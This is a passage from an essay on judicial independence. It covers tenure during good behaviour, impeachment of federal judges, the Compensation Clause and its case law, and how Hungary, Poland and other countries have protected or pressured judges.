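Alexander Hamilton defended the clause in May 1788 in *Federalist 78*, one of a series of essays urging New York to ratify the Constitution. He wrote that the executive controls force and the legislature controls money, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and needs the executive's help even to carry out its decisions. He argued that a branch this weak is always in danger of being overpowered or intimidated by the others, and that nothing would strengthen it as much as permanent tenure.

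Hamilton argued that this weakness mattered because courts had to enforce the Constitution's limits on the legislature, such as the ban on punishing people without a trial. Those limits would mean nothing unless courts could refuse to apply a statute that broke them. He denied that this power made judges superior to legislators. The people had adopted the Constitution, so a judge who preferred it to a statute was following the people rather than their agents. But a judge would need unusual firmness to oppose the legislature, particularly when a majority of voters temporarily sided with it. Secure tenure would also help judges soften unjust laws that fell on particular groups, and legislators who expected this might be more careful about passing such laws.

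Next he considered appointing judges for limited periods. If the president or Congress controlled reappointment, judges would try to please whichever one did. If both had to agree, judges would be afraid to offend either, and if the people chose, judges would think too much about popularity. Shepherd much later found that American state judges favoured government litigants more as reappointment approached, which fits this argument fairly well.

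Hamilton's last reason was that few people have both the learning and the honesty to be judges, who must master a large body of statutes and precedents. Those who do can usually earn well as lawyers, and would not give up their practices for a temporary post.

The steps in Hamilton's argument are not equally strong. He first called the courts harmless, then gave them the power to set aside laws, which was what worried his opponents. One opponent, quoted by the Federal Judicial Center, warned that judges in this position would soon "feel themselves independent of heaven itself". Hamilton's argument against limited terms is also largely an argument against reappointment. It is much weaker against a single long term, to which only his point about recruitment applies.

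### Removal by impeachment

Removing a federal judge begins with impeachment, in which the House of Representatives votes by simple majority to bring charges. The Senate then holds a trial and can convict only if two-thirds of the members present agree. A convicted judge loses office, and the Senate may also bar the judge from future federal office. Criminal punishment requires a separate prosecution. The president has no part in the process, unlike the Crown in removal on address.

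The first judge to lose office this way was John Pickering of New Hampshire in 1804. He had behaved wildly on the bench and was probably both alcoholic and insane. Impeachment suited his case badly because it was not clear that an insane man had committed a crime, but the Constitution offered no other way to remove him.

The case of Samuel Chase was more dangerous for the courts. Chase was a Supreme Court justice and a fierce supporter of the Federalists, who had lost the presidency and Congress to Thomas Jefferson's Republicans in the 1800 elections. The Republicans abolished a set of new judgeships in 1802, and in 1803 Chase told a Baltimore grand jury that this and other Republican measures were leading the country to mob rule. Jefferson privately asked a Republican congressman whether such an attack should go unpunished, and the House impeached Chase in 1804. The eight articles covered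 the speech and his conduct in several earlier trials, including his harshness towards the defence in the treason trial of John Fries and the sedition trial of James Callender.

Republicans disagreed about what they had to prove. According to John Quincy Adams, then a senator, his colleague William Giles said that impeachment need not involve any crime. In Giles's view, Congress could tell a judge that he held dangerous opinions and add, "We want your offices". Chase's lawyers argued that the Constitution required an offence for which a court could convict him.

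Conviction required 23 of the Senate's 34 votes, so the 25 Republicans could have convicted Chase without any Federalist votes. On 1 March 1805 they fell short on every article. The highest vote against him was 19 to 15, on the article about his Baltimore speech, and six Republicans voted to acquit him on every article. He remained on the Court until he died in 1811.

Under Dickinson's rule, Chase would probably have been removed, because a majority of each house had voted against him and Jefferson would very likely have agreed to remove him. He stayed in office because conviction required two-thirds of the Senate.

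An acquittal does not bind later Congresses, and the senators did not have to give reasons. Some may have disliked Giles's theory, while others may have thought the charges unproved. Still, politicians took the result to mean that Congress should not remove judges for their rulings or opinions, and the Senate has not removed one for that reason since. The trial also made judges more careful about giving political speeches from the bench.

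From 1803 to the end of 2025 the House impeached 15 federal judges, and the Senate convicted eight of them.

| Outcome | Number | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted and removed | 8 | Pickering (1804), Humphreys (1862), Archbald (1913), Ritter (1936), Claiborne (1986), Hastings (1989), Nixon (1989), Porteous (2010) |
| Acquitted | 4 | Chase (1805), Peck (1831), Swayne (1905), Louderback (1933) |
| Resigned before a verdict | 3 | Delahay (1873), English (1926), Kent (2009) |

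West Humphreys lost his judgeship for joining the Confederacy. Most removals since 1900 have been for corruption, tax offences or lying under oath. The number of removals somewhat understates the effect of impeachment, since other judges have resigned when an investigation began.

In 2025 some House Republicans tried to impeach judges who had ruled against President Trump's administration. Their best-known target was James Boasberg, a judge in Washington who had ordered a halt to deportations under a 1798 wartime law. Trump called for Boasberg's impeachment on 18 March. The same day Chief Justice John Roberts replied that impeachment "is not an appropriate response to disagreement concerning a judicial decision". Members filed resolutions against several other judges, but none led to impeachment that year. The House instead passed a bill to limit the reach of district judges' orders. In January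 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on impeaching Boasberg and Deborah Boardman, a Maryland judge whose critics thought one of her sentences was too lenient.

The Senate's two-thirds rule makes such attempts unlikely to succeed. Republicans held 53 of its 100 seats at the time, so if every senator voted, they would have needed 14 votes from outside the party to convict. Even without a vote, a resolution may have some effect on other judges, who can learn from it what sort of ruling will bring them public attention and perhaps threats.

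### Could a court remove a judge?

Impeachment is slow even when the facts are clear. Harry Claiborne, a federal judge in Nevada, went to prison in 1986 for filing false tax returns. He refused to resign and kept drawing his judicial salary until the Senate removed him that October.

Saikrishna Prakash and Steven Smith, in *How to Remove a Federal Judge* (2006), argue that Congress could provide an alternative to impeachment by passing a law that allows courts to try judges for misbehaviour and remove those found guilty. In English and early American law, they maintain, a person who held an office during good behaviour lost it if a court found that he had misbehaved. Many such officeholders were not judges. Impeachment was a separate procedure that also applied to officials who served at pleasure, so "good behaviour" can't have referred to it. The delegates of 1787 used the phrase without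 defining it, so they presumably meant it in the usual sense.

The Adams-Brattle exchange gives this history some support. Brattle thought a judge could lose his office only after a hearing and a judgment of misbehaviour, and he did not assume that the judgment had to come from a legislature. Both men also quoted an English lawyer on Justice Archer, whom Charles II had forced off the bench even though his commission entitled him to serve during good behaviour. Archer legally remained a judge until he died, and official records continued to include his name.

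Martin Redish replied in 2006 that the older meaning of the phrase mattered less than its place in a constitution designed to protect judges from the other branches. If Congress could create new ways to remove judges by ordinary statute, a simple majority in each house and the president's signature could bypass the two-thirds rule. Hamilton's *Federalist 79* also counts against Prakash and Smith's view, since it says that impeachment was the Constitution's only provision for removing judges.

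Prakash and Smith have a fairly strong case about what the phrase meant in England, but the reply seems stronger on what the Convention was trying to do, since the delegates had just refused to let simple majorities and the president remove judges. A trial before other judges with secure tenure would be less dangerous than removal on address, but an executive that decided whom to prosecute could still threaten judges who ruled against it.

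Congress has not passed a law of this kind. In 1980 it set up a procedure for complaints against federal judges. Councils of judges can reprimand a colleague or temporarily stop assigning that judge new cases, but the statute expressly forbids the councils to remove an Article III judge.

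## How the pay guarantee works

Under the Compensation Clause, federal judges must receive their pay "at stated Times", and Congress may not reduce it "during their Continuance in Office".

Hamilton made the best-known argument for the Compensation Clause in *The Judiciary Continued*, *Federalist* No. 79. He wrote that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will", so courts could never be separate from a legislature that decided from time to time whether to pay the judges. Some states, such as Massachusetts, had promised their judges "permanent" salaries, but Hamilton thought experience had shown that the word was too vague to stop legislatures from evading the promise. The Compensation Clause was more definite because it barred Congress from cutting a judge's pay while the judge was in office. *Taxation, Compensation, and Judicial Independence* (Entin and Jensen, 2006)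 quotes Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1833 that without this clause the guarantee of tenure would be "a mere mockery".

### Why Congress may raise judges' pay

The clause forbids pay cuts but allows raises, and the delegates of 1787 argued more than once about whether to allow raises. Virginia's delegates had proposed barring both raises and cuts for sitting judges. On 18 July Gouverneur Morris asked the Convention to allow raises. Benjamin Franklin agreed, because money might lose value and the courts' work might grow with the population.

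James Madison objected that judges who wanted a raise might be too obliging towards the legislature, perhaps when leading legislators had cases in court, though he accepted that pay cuts posed a greater risk. To deal with inflation, he suggested tying salaries to the price of wheat or something else of lasting value. Morris replied that the value of wheat could change too, and so could the style of living expected of a judge. Morris won the vote by six states to two. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Will* (1980), suggested that the delegates may also have remembered Virginia's bad experience of paying its clergy in tobacco.

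Madison tried again in late August. George Mason supported him and proposed paying higher salaries only to newly appointed judges. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney thought it would look bad if new judges earned more than old ones, and Morris pointed out that a judge could resign and take a new appointment at the higher rate. After losing this vote, Madison and Edmund Randolph proposed that no raise take effect until three years after Congress passed it. The Convention rejected that as well. It was probably the best of Madison's proposals, since a raise delayed three years is a poor reward for a particular ruling but can still offset rising prices.

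The president's pay, by contrast, can neither rise nor fall during a term. Hamilton explained that a salary fixed at the start of four years would usually still be adequate at the end, while a judge might serve for decades.

One opponent of the Constitution, who wrote as the Federal Farmer, worried instead about falling prices. If Congress raised judges' salaries when prices were high, it could not lower the salaries after prices fell, even for good reason. Since then, rising prices have been a much bigger threat to judges' pay.

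### Salaries instead of fees

English judges in this period took fees from litigants as well as a salary, and some colonial judges lived largely on fees. The Constitution does not forbid fees, but Pfander (2008), in *Judicial Compensation and the Definition of Judicial Power in the Early Republic*, argues that the wording of the clause implies a salary. The clause requires payment "at stated Times", whereas fees fell due at various points in a lawsuit. Fees also rose and fell with the amount of business, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that pay must never go down.

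The form of payment matters because fees give judges a financial interest in hearing more cases. English courts used legal fictions to take on disputes outside their original powers. Daniel Klerman, another scholar whom Pfander cites, suggests that fees may also have led judges to favour plaintiffs, because plaintiffs chose which court to use.

A salaried judge has the opposite incentive, because new work brings no extra money. In the 1790s the Supreme Court justices refused to decide veterans' pension claims or to give the executive legal advice. They gave constitutional reasons, and Pfander accepts that these mattered, but he thinks self-interest may have made them more attractive. The justices also paid their own travel costs when they sat in courts around the country, so they kept more of their salaries if they travelled less.

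An early case treated fees as protected pay. In 1801 Congress allowed justices of the peace in the District of Columbia to charge certain fees, and it later abolished those fees. One justice, Benjamin More, kept charging them, and the government prosecuted him over a fee of twelve and a half cents, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Judicial Compensation Clause*. A federal court held that Congress could abolish the fees for future justices but not for those already in office. The Supreme Court dismissed the government's appeal for lack of jurisdiction. Likewise, Congress today can set lower salaries for new judges but cannot cut a sitting judge's salary.

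### When a tax counts as a cut

Congress can also take money from judges by taxing them. If the clause didn't apply to taxes at all, Congress could achieve the effect of a pay cut by imposing a special tax on judges. But a ban on every tax would exempt judges from an obligation that everyone else has.

The question first came up during the Civil War, when a new income tax took 3% of judges' salaries. Chief Justice Roger Taney protested to the Treasury in 1863 that a legislature able to take 3% could take more whenever it liked. He thought no federal judge could properly hear a lawsuit about the tax, since they all had a stake in the result. The Attorney General agreed with Taney in 1869, and the government refunded the tax in 1873.

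The Supreme Court adopted the same view in *Evans v. Gore* (1920). Walter Evans had been a federal judge in Kentucky for about 20 years when Congress extended the modern income tax to judges' salaries. The Court saw no real difference between paying a judge less and paying him in full but taking some of it back. It found no exception in the clause for taxes that other people also paid. In *Miles v. Graham* (1925) it exempted even Samuel Graham, a judge who had taken office after the tax became law. This is hard to follow, since the tax had applied to his salary from his first day and so had not reduced it.

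The Court changed its position in 1939, when it upheld another statute, which taxed only judges who took office after June 1932, in *O'Malley v. Woodrough*. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that judges were also citizens and that asking them to pay a general tax did not threaten their independence. This reasoning rejected the basis for *Miles* and most of the basis for *Evans*, but the Court did not expressly overrule *Evans* until *United States v. Hatter* in 2001.

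*Hatter* concerned the wage taxes that fund Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, and Social Security pensions. Nearly all federal employees had been exempt from both taxes. Congress applied the Medicare tax to judges' salaries in 1983 and the Social Security tax in 1984. Terry Hatter, a district judge in California, and seven colleagues sued in 1989. The sums were small at first. According to the Department of Justice's brief in *United States v. Hatter*, the first Social Security deduction took $328.95 from a district judge's monthly pay.

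The Supreme Court upheld the Medicare tax, holding that Congress may apply a general, non-discriminatory tax to judges regardless of when they were appointed. But all seven justices who took part agreed that the Social Security tax was invalid for judges who were already in office when it began. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, concluded that Congress had singled judges out. Congress had let about 96% of existing federal employees choose whether to join Social Security, but gave judges no choice. Judges were also almost the only federal employees who ended up worse off, because they had never had to contribute to their pensions and so had no existing contribution to offset the new tax. Most had already earned Social Security benefits in earlier jobs, so they gained almost nothing by paying it.

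The government also argued that later pay raises, which were much larger than the tax, had ended any violation. The Court disagreed, because those raises had restored only part of what judges had lost to inflation.

Entin and Jensen welcome the end of *Evans* but think the Court was wrong about Social Security. They object mainly that the tax had no effect on judicial independence. Congress wanted money for the pension system, and the Court itself found no sign of hostility to judges. The change also brought judges into line with most other American workers, so it looks discriminatory only when judges are compared with other federal employees. Finally, they argue that the Court caused the problem itself. *Evans* was still the law when Congress created Social Security in 1935, so Congress had good reason to leave judges out. After abandoning the reasoning of *Evans*, the Court treated the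 end of the exemption as an attack on those who had benefited from it.

Breyer answered that judges should not have to prove a hostile motive, because legislators who wanted to punish the courts could easily hide one. That is a sensible general rule. Entin and Jensen reply that 535 members of Congress could hardly plan this without leaving evidence, but a court might still find it awkward to search for that evidence. However, their criticism is persuasive on the facts of *Hatter*. The judges lost a tax advantage they had enjoyed largely because of the Court's own mistake, and it is hard to imagine any of them ruling differently for fear of having to make a pension contribution.

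The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule would go further and limit the clause to direct cuts in salary, partly because the judges who interpret it have a financial interest in reading it broadly. This would simplify the rule but would also allow a tax on judges alone. Entin and Jensen would forbid such a tax, even though they consider it almost unthinkable.

### When a promised raise becomes protected

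In 1975 Congress entitled judges to the same annual cost-of-living raises as other federal employees. In each of the next four years, it stopped or reduced the raise for senior officials in all three branches. A group of district judges sued on behalf of all federal judges, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Will*.

The justices first had to decide whether they could hear it, since every federal judge stood to gain. They relied on the rule of necessity, under which a judge with an interest in a case must still decide it if nobody else can. (The earliest recorded use, from 1430, allowed the Chancellor of Oxford to judge a case to which he was himself a party.)

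They then held that a raise becomes protected when it takes effect, not when Congress promises it. The raises were due on 1 October, the first day of the government's financial year, so each year's result depended on whether the president had signed the law against the raise before that day.

| Raise due | Size of raise | President signed the law stopping or reducing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
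| 1 October 1976 | 4.8% | 1 October 1976 | Judges kept the raise |
| 1 October 1977 | 7.1% | 11 July 1977 | Congress could stop the raise |
| 1 October 1978 | 5.5% | 30 September 1978 | Congress could stop the raise |
| 1 October 1979 | 12.9% | 12 October 1979 | Judges kept the raise |

In 1976 the raise took effect at the start of the day, and the president signed the repeal during business hours. The government asked the Court to ignore fractions of a day, as courts often do, but the Court refused. The judges' raise had already been in effect for some hours, so Congress could not take it back. It made no difference that members of Congress and senior executive officials had lost the same raise, because the Constitution did not protect them in the same way. So although Congress may tax judges along with everyone else, it may not cut their salaries even if it cuts everyone else's.

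For the two middle years, the judges argued that the 1975 formula had become part of their pay. The Court answered that this would let judges force Congress to carry out a plan for future raises, even though the Constitution leaves the size of salaries to Congress. It added that binding Congress to an index would be ironic, since the Constitutional Convention had rejected Madison's proposal to tie judges' pay to the price of wheat.

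Congress made a more definite promise in the Ethics Reform Act of 1989. The Act strictly limited the outside income that judges could earn and banned fees for speeches. In return, judges would get an automatic raise whenever other federal employees got one. The raise would follow a published index of private-sector wages, up to 5% a year. The ban on speaking fees was a sacrifice for some, since 400 of the 935 judges in 1987 had reported outside earnings. But Congress blocked the judges' raises in 1995, 1996, 1997 and 1999, and judges got no raise in 2007 and 2010 because Congress had not specifically authorised the money.

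The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears many money claims against the government, at first thought *Will* settled the matter in Congress's favour, but it changed its mind by ten votes to two in *Beer v. United States* (2012). The raises in *Will* had depended on reports, committees and the president's discretion, so judges could not count on them. The 1989 law set a mechanical formula for raises, and judges had accepted limits on their other income as part of that law. The court enforced a promise Congress had chosen to make. The Washington Legal Foundation (2012), a conservative legal group, pointed out that the court did not hold that judges were entitled to protection against inflation. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

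The result in *Beer* seems fair to the judges, but it is hard to reconcile with *Will*. In *Will*, the Supreme Court decided that protection begins when a raise takes effect, not when Congress enacts the formula for it. *Beer* makes an exception for formulas that are precise enough, which may discourage Congress from enacting another such formula.

State courts have also disagreed about when a raise becomes protected. Entin (2011) explains in *Getting What You Pay For* that the Supreme Court of Illinois held in 2004 that judges' cost-of-living raises had been protected since 1990, when the legislature accepted the report containing them. Pennsylvania legislators raised their own pay and the judges' pay in the middle of the night in July 2005, then repealed the raises that November after a public outcry. The state's supreme court restored the judges' raise. By then one of its members had already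 lost an election to stay on the court, so a judge with a protected salary could still lose the job over a raise.

### Which judges the clause covers

The clause covers only Article III judges. In 1932, during the Depression, Congress cut the pay of judges earning more than $10,000 a year but exempted those whose pay the Constitution protected. Judges of three courts in Washington claimed the exemption, and in two 1933 decisions the Supreme Court determined which of them were Article III judges.

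In *O'Donoghue v. United States* the Court held that judges of the District of Columbia's higher courts were Article III judges, so the Constitution protected their salaries. In *Williams v. United States* it held that judges of the Court of Claims were not, because that court heard claims for money against the federal government, which Congress could have settled without a court. The reasoning has a legal logic, but it had the odd result that the judges who heard these claims had no constitutional protection for their pay, although Klerman and Mahoney put people the government owes money among those who most need an independent judge. Samuel Graham had sat on the same court, so under *Williams* the clause he relied on to win his 1925 tax case had not applied to him. Congress made the Court of Claims an Article III court in 1953.

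The clause leaves out many people who do judicial work for the federal government, including bankruptcy judges, magistrate judges, Tax Court judges and the administrative law judges who hear cases inside agencies. Congress may protect their pay by statute, but it can also repeal the statute.

Pensions have weaker protection than salaries. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes retired in January 1932, and Congress cut his pension that year. It could not have cut his pay if he had stayed on the Court. In *Booth v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court protected the pay of retired judges who still heard cases, but by implication not that of judges who had left the bench entirely.

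### What inflation does to a protected salary

The clause protects the dollar amount of a judge's salary, but inflation reduces what that amount buys. If a salary stays at $200,000 for ten years while prices rise by 3% a year, prices will end up about 1.34 times as high (1.03¹⁰). The salary will then buy only what about $149,000 would have bought at the start, a loss of about 26% of its value.

American judges have had losses on this scale. According to Entin and Jensen, the real value of a Supreme Court justice's salary fell by 37.3% between 1969 and 2002, and that of district and circuit judges by 23.5%. The worst period was the 1970s. In *Atkins v. United States* (1977), a group of judges argued that they had lost 34.4% in six years and that this was an unconstitutional reduction. The Court of Claims rejected the argument.

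These losses probably arose because Congress has often linked judges' pay to its own and members dislike voting themselves a raise, not because Congress wanted to punish judges. In his report published in January 2007, Chief Justice John Roberts called the failure to raise judges' pay a "constitutional crisis." The evidence that low pay drives judges away is weaker than that phrase implies. A study of resignations from 1789 to 1992, cited by Entin and Jensen, found only 21 judges who had given low pay as a reason, though another 49 had left for private practice or other work. Nobody knows how many good lawyers refused to become judges because of the pay.

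Inflation also makes judges need raises, and a legislature that can grant or refuse them can use them as a reward. Suppose the judge paid 200 a year hopes for a 10% raise, worth 20 a year over the ten years left in office. If an unwelcome ruling would lower the chance of the raise from 80% to 50%, its expected cost to the judge is 0.30 × 20 × 10 = 60. In the earlier example, the risk of dismissal that remained under secure tenure had an expected cost of only 8 for the same judge. So even with both guarantees, the hope of a raise may influence a judge more than the risk of dismissal.

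Madison raised this objection, and the Convention accepted the risk. The danger is smaller than the example suggests, because Congress normally raises pay for a whole class of judges at once. One district judge among hundreds has little influence on whether that happens. The nine Supreme Court justices have more reason to think their rulings will affect their pay.

### How other countries protect judges' pay

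Bans on cutting judges' pay are common in American state constitutions, but according to *Judicial Independence, the Power of the Purse, and Inherent Judicial Powers* they are among the least-used constitutional protections for judges worldwide. Other countries have had to decide whether judges should share in general pay cuts.

In 1931 the British government cut senior judges' salaries by a fifth, from £5,000 to £4,000, under the National Economy Act, which let it reduce the pay of people in "His Majesty's Service". It was cutting public pay generally, and prices had been falling for years, so the judges' real loss was less than a fifth and less than the loss from the ten-year freeze above. The judges were alarmed because ministers had cut their pay by order, as they might for any other employee. They protested to the prime minister that they were not servants of the Crown in the way that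 civil servants were. The Judiciary (Safeguarding) Bill of 1934 would have protected their salaries from such cuts, but it never became law. Under the Supreme Court Act 1981, ministers can raise the salaries of senior judges in England and Wales but not reduce them, though Parliament could still reduce them by passing another Act.

Canada allows cuts to judges' pay but controls how governments make them. In *Reference re Remuneration of Judges of the Provincial Court*, the Supreme Court of Canada held in 1997 that a government must first put any cut, raise or freeze to an independent commission. The commission must also meet every few years even if the government proposes nothing, so that inflation cannot erode it. Judges may not bargain with the government over their salaries, and pay may never fall so low that judges become open to pressure.

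A government can reject the commission's advice, but it must give reasons that a court can review. In 2005 Canada's Supreme Court considered four provinces that had refused raises recommended by their commissions. It asked whether each government had given a legitimate reason with a reasonable basis in fact, and whether it had taken the whole process seriously. Three provinces passed, and Quebec had to reconsider. The Canadian system therefore gives judges less certainty against pay cuts than the American clause does, but more protection against a long freeze. It also makes it harder for a government to use a raise as a reward.

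European Union law also allows some cuts to judges' pay. Portugal reduced public salaries in 2014 to bring down its deficit, and an association of Portuguese judges challenged the reduction for judges of the Court of Auditors. In its 2018 judgment in case C-64/16, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that adequate pay is essential to judicial independence, but it accepted the cuts because they were limited, temporary and applied to many public officials besides judges.

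The Court of Justice went into more detail in February 2025, in joined cases from Poland and Lithuania (C-146/23 and C-374/23). Polish law tied judges' pay to the average wage, but the legislature had set the formula aside and given judges less than it required. (This was separate from Poland's use of pay cuts to discipline individual judges.) The Lithuanian judges complained that their pay had fallen behind and depended on politicians' decisions. The court held that legislatures and governments may set judges' pay, provided that the rules are objective, foreseeable and transparent and that the pay suits the importance of the work, given the country's economy and average wage. They may depart from the usual rules to protect public finances, but the measure must be necessary, proportionate and temporary, must not single out judges, and must be open to review by a court.

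The Polish formula was much like the American one of 1989. Under *Beer*, Congress could not withhold the promised raises from sitting judges, whereas a European legislature can suspend such a formula temporarily if it has a good enough reason. The European rule seems fairer to other public employees in a financial crisis. It also relies on courts to recognise when a crisis is real and when a temporary measure has lasted too long.

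## Pressure that the guarantees leave open

Each guarantee covers a particular means of pressure, so a government that wants different rulings or different judges can look for a means that neither covers. Some remove judges without dismissing them. Others leave judges in office but penalize them for unwelcome rulings, or make those rulings useless to the people who won the cases.

### Abolishing the office

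In February 1801, a few weeks before they lost power, the Federalists in Congress created 16 judgeships on new circuit courts. President John Adams filled them with his supporters. The new courts spared Supreme Court justices from travelling the country to hold circuit courts themselves. But Jefferson's Republicans thought the defeated party was retreating into jobs for life.

The Republicans could not dismiss the new judges, because they held office during good behaviour. In March 1802 they repealed the Act that had created the courts, which abolished the judgeships on 1 July. They argued that Congress could abolish lower courts because the Constitution let it create them, and that nobody could hold an office that no longer existed. Gouverneur Morris, now a senator, answered that this was like promising not to drown a man and then sinking the boat under him. His objection is strong, because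 on the Republicans' view Congress could remove any lower-court judge by replacing one court with another.

The Supreme Court considered the repeal in *Stuart v. Laird* (1803). John Laird had won a judgment against Hugh Stuart in one of the new courts, and after the repeal the case passed to a restored circuit court. Stuart argued that the repeal was unconstitutional and the transfer therefore void. The Court held that Congress could set up lower courts as it chose and move cases between them. It did not decide whether the 16 judges had lawfully lost their offices, since none of them was a party to the case. The justices also had reason to be cautious, because the Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and had already changed the Court's calendar so that it did not sit for more than a year. In 1803 the displaced judges asked Congress for their salaries but did not receive them.

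The repeal therefore bypassed both guarantees, and no court stopped it. Congress did something similar in 1863, when it replaced a court in Washington that included a judge it suspected of disloyalty. But when it abolished the Commerce Court in 1913, it kept the judges on as members of other courts.

A legislature can also add new judges to outvote the sitting ones. In 2023 several members of Congress proposed enlarging the Supreme Court from 9 justices to 13, according to the Daily Journal's *The founders didn't foresee the erosion of judicial independence*, but the bill never got out of committee. In interviews for *Blurring Institutional Boundaries*, more than two dozen sitting federal judges tended to worry more about proposals that threatened courts' formal powers than about those that challenged policies judges had set.

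### Changing the retirement age

Many countries give judges tenure until a fixed age. A legislature can remove many judges at once by lowering that age, as Hungary and Poland did.

| | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement age | From 70 to 62 | From 70 to 65 |
| Law took effect | 1 January 2012 | 3 April 2018 |
| Judges covered by the case | Judges generally | Supreme Court judges |
| Sitting judges affected | 234 or about 274 | 27 of 72 |
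| EU court's main ground | Age discrimination | Judicial independence |

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to write a new constitution. Parliament then lowered the retirement age for judges. This forced out about 274 judges according to Halmai (2017), in *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges*, or 234 according to Diritti Comparati's *The final blow to the Hungarian law lowering judges’ retirement age*. Senior judges tend to be older, so the change affected them most, including four of the five presidents of appeal courts and 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges. In June 2011 parliament had also suspended judicial appointments until the new system began, which left the vacant leadership posts for the new administration to fill.

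Hungary's government said it wanted to give public employees the same retirement age and make room for younger lawyers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber), 6 November 2012* (2012), Hungary argued that judges had been privileged because they could work until 70 and some could draw a pension on top of their salary.

The court accepted these aims but not the method. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012), judges had little time to prepare for a pension at least 30% lower than their salary. Hungary was also lowering the retirement age for judges just before raising the general retirement age from 62 to 65. The change would help young lawyers only briefly, because eight age groups of judges would leave in 2012 but only one in 2013.

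These are good reasons, but they have little to do with courts. The judgment rested on an employment directive and applied equally to prosecutors and notaries. Hungary's Constitutional Court had already dealt with judicial independence in July 2012, when it struck down the new retirement age for judges as an arbitrary change in their status. Two dissenting members argued that independence protects a judge's decision in a particular case, not the judge's continued appointment. Their argument seems wrong, because a judge who can lose office under the next general law still has a reason to please those who write it.

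The Constitutional Court ruled on 16 July, 16 days after the first group of judges had to retire, but its ruling did not automatically reinstate them. Orbán said the next day that the new system would stay. According to Halmai, the head of the new National Judicial Office could have asked the president to reinstate the judges, but told them to go to the labour courts. In 2013 parliament set the retirement age at 65, to be phased in over ten years, and let the judges choose between returning and receiving compensation. Judges who had led courts generally could not get those posts back once someone else had filled them.

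The new constitution also ended the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, who had criticised the court reforms, three and a half years early. The government cut short the term of the country's data protection supervisor at about the same time. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2016 that Hungary had violated Baka's rights, but it could award him only money.

Poland's law gave the government an additional means of pressure. Supreme Court judges who had reached 65 could apply to stay on, and the president decided whether to let them, with no set criteria or court review. A judge approaching 65 therefore had much the same reason to please the president as a judge hoping for reappointment. The law also required the court's First President, Małgorzata Gersdorf, to leave, but she kept coming to work because the constitution gave her a six-year term that ran until April 2020.

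The Court of Justice of the European Union held that both the lower retirement age for sitting judges and the president's discretion broke EU law (*The Polish legislation concerning the lowering of the retirement age of judges*, 2019). It had a better legal basis than in 2012, because it had held in the Portuguese pay case of 2018 that EU law requires member states to keep their courts independent. This time it also looked at the government's motives. EUbusiness reports that the court thought the number of judges affected and the shortening of Gersdorf's term raised "serious doubts as to the real aims of that reform".

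By then the Polish judges were back at work. In October 2018 the court had provisionally ordered Poland to reinstate them, and it confirmed the order on 17 December (European Sources Online, *CJEU Case C-619/18*). Poland changed the law with effect from January 2019. The order probably helped the judges more than the final judgment did, because it came before the government could replace most of them. Lowering the retirement age would not work against Article III judges, who have no retirement age.

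### Discipline

A government can also use the exception for misconduct. In November 2019 Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in the Polish city of Olsztyn, was hearing an appeal from a decision by a judge whom the National Council of the Judiciary had nominated. Poland had reorganised the Council so that parliament, rather than judges, chose most of its members. Juszczyszyn doubted whether the Council was independent enough to nominate judges, and ordered parliament's staff to produce the lists of people who had supported the Council members' candidacies.

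Within days the justice minister ended Juszczyszyn's temporary posting to a higher court. On 4 February 2020 the Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber suspended him and cut his pay by 40%. The reorganised Council, whose legitimacy he had questioned, had selected the members of that chamber.

He was still formally a judge and had lost pay only through a disciplinary procedure, but the suspension kept him from deciding cases for more than two years, until May 2022. His court's president then put him on leave and moved him from civil to family cases. Neither step affected his tenure or salary.

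In *Juszczyszyn v. Poland* (October 2022), the Strasbourg court held that the Disciplinary Chamber was not an independent tribunal established by law. It also found that the main purpose of the measures against Juszczyszyn had been to punish him and discourage him from examining how other judges had gained their posts. Courts do not often make such a finding about a government's motives. The judgment came after his suspension had ended, and fines had probably done more to stop the chamber. The EU's Court of Justice had ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work, and from October 2021 fined it €1 million a day for not complying. Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022.

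American officials have tried milder versions of this. The Daily Journal criticises the Trump administration for pursuing disciplinary charges against judges and for suing every federal judge in Maryland. In August 2025, a judge from Virginia dismissed the lawsuit, which had challenged a standing order that briefly delayed deportations. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit or complaint takes up judges' time and shows other judges which rulings may lead to one.

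### Promotion

Using promotion as a reward is harder to forbid, because someone has to choose the judges of higher courts and a candidate's record ought to count. A judge who misses a promotion keeps the same office and salary, so neither guarantee applies. Halmai explains that under the Hungarian reforms, the head of the National Judicial Office could promote or demote any sitting judge, and the judge had no procedure for contesting the decision.

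Salzberger and Fenn (1999), in *Judicial Independence*, tested whether British governments used promotion in this way. Judges of the English Court of Appeal had tenure during good behaviour, but in practice the Lord Chancellor, a cabinet minister, decided which of them would join the country's highest court, then part of the House of Lords. The study tested William Landes and Richard Posner's theory that politicians gain from independent courts, because such courts keep enforcing a law as intended after the government that passed it has gone. If so, a government might choose not to punish judges even when it could do so without repercussions.

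The data covered 461 judgments between 1951 and 1986 in cases where someone had sued a minister or a government department. The judgments contained around 1,200 individual opinions by 64 judges, 27 of whom were later promoted. On average, a judge decided against the government in 24% of these cases. Salzberger and Fenn estimated how a judge's record affected the chance of promotion in any given year. They allowed for length of service, age at appointment and signs of quality, such as how often the House of Lords overturned the judge.

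They found that ruling against the government did little harm by itself. It mattered when a judge also tended to reverse lower courts. If R is the percentage of cases in which a judge reversed the court below, each additional percentage point of rulings against the government changed the expected wait for promotion by about

−3.56% + (0.14% × R).

With R at 28, close to the median judge, the wait for promotion grows by less than 0.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. With R at 55, close to the most active tenth of judges, it grows by about 4.1%, or nearly six months on an average expected wait of 11.7 years. Poor work also delayed promotion, with each extra percentage point of decisions overturned by the House of Lords adding about 0.11 years. Governments did not seem to favour judges whom their own party had appointed.

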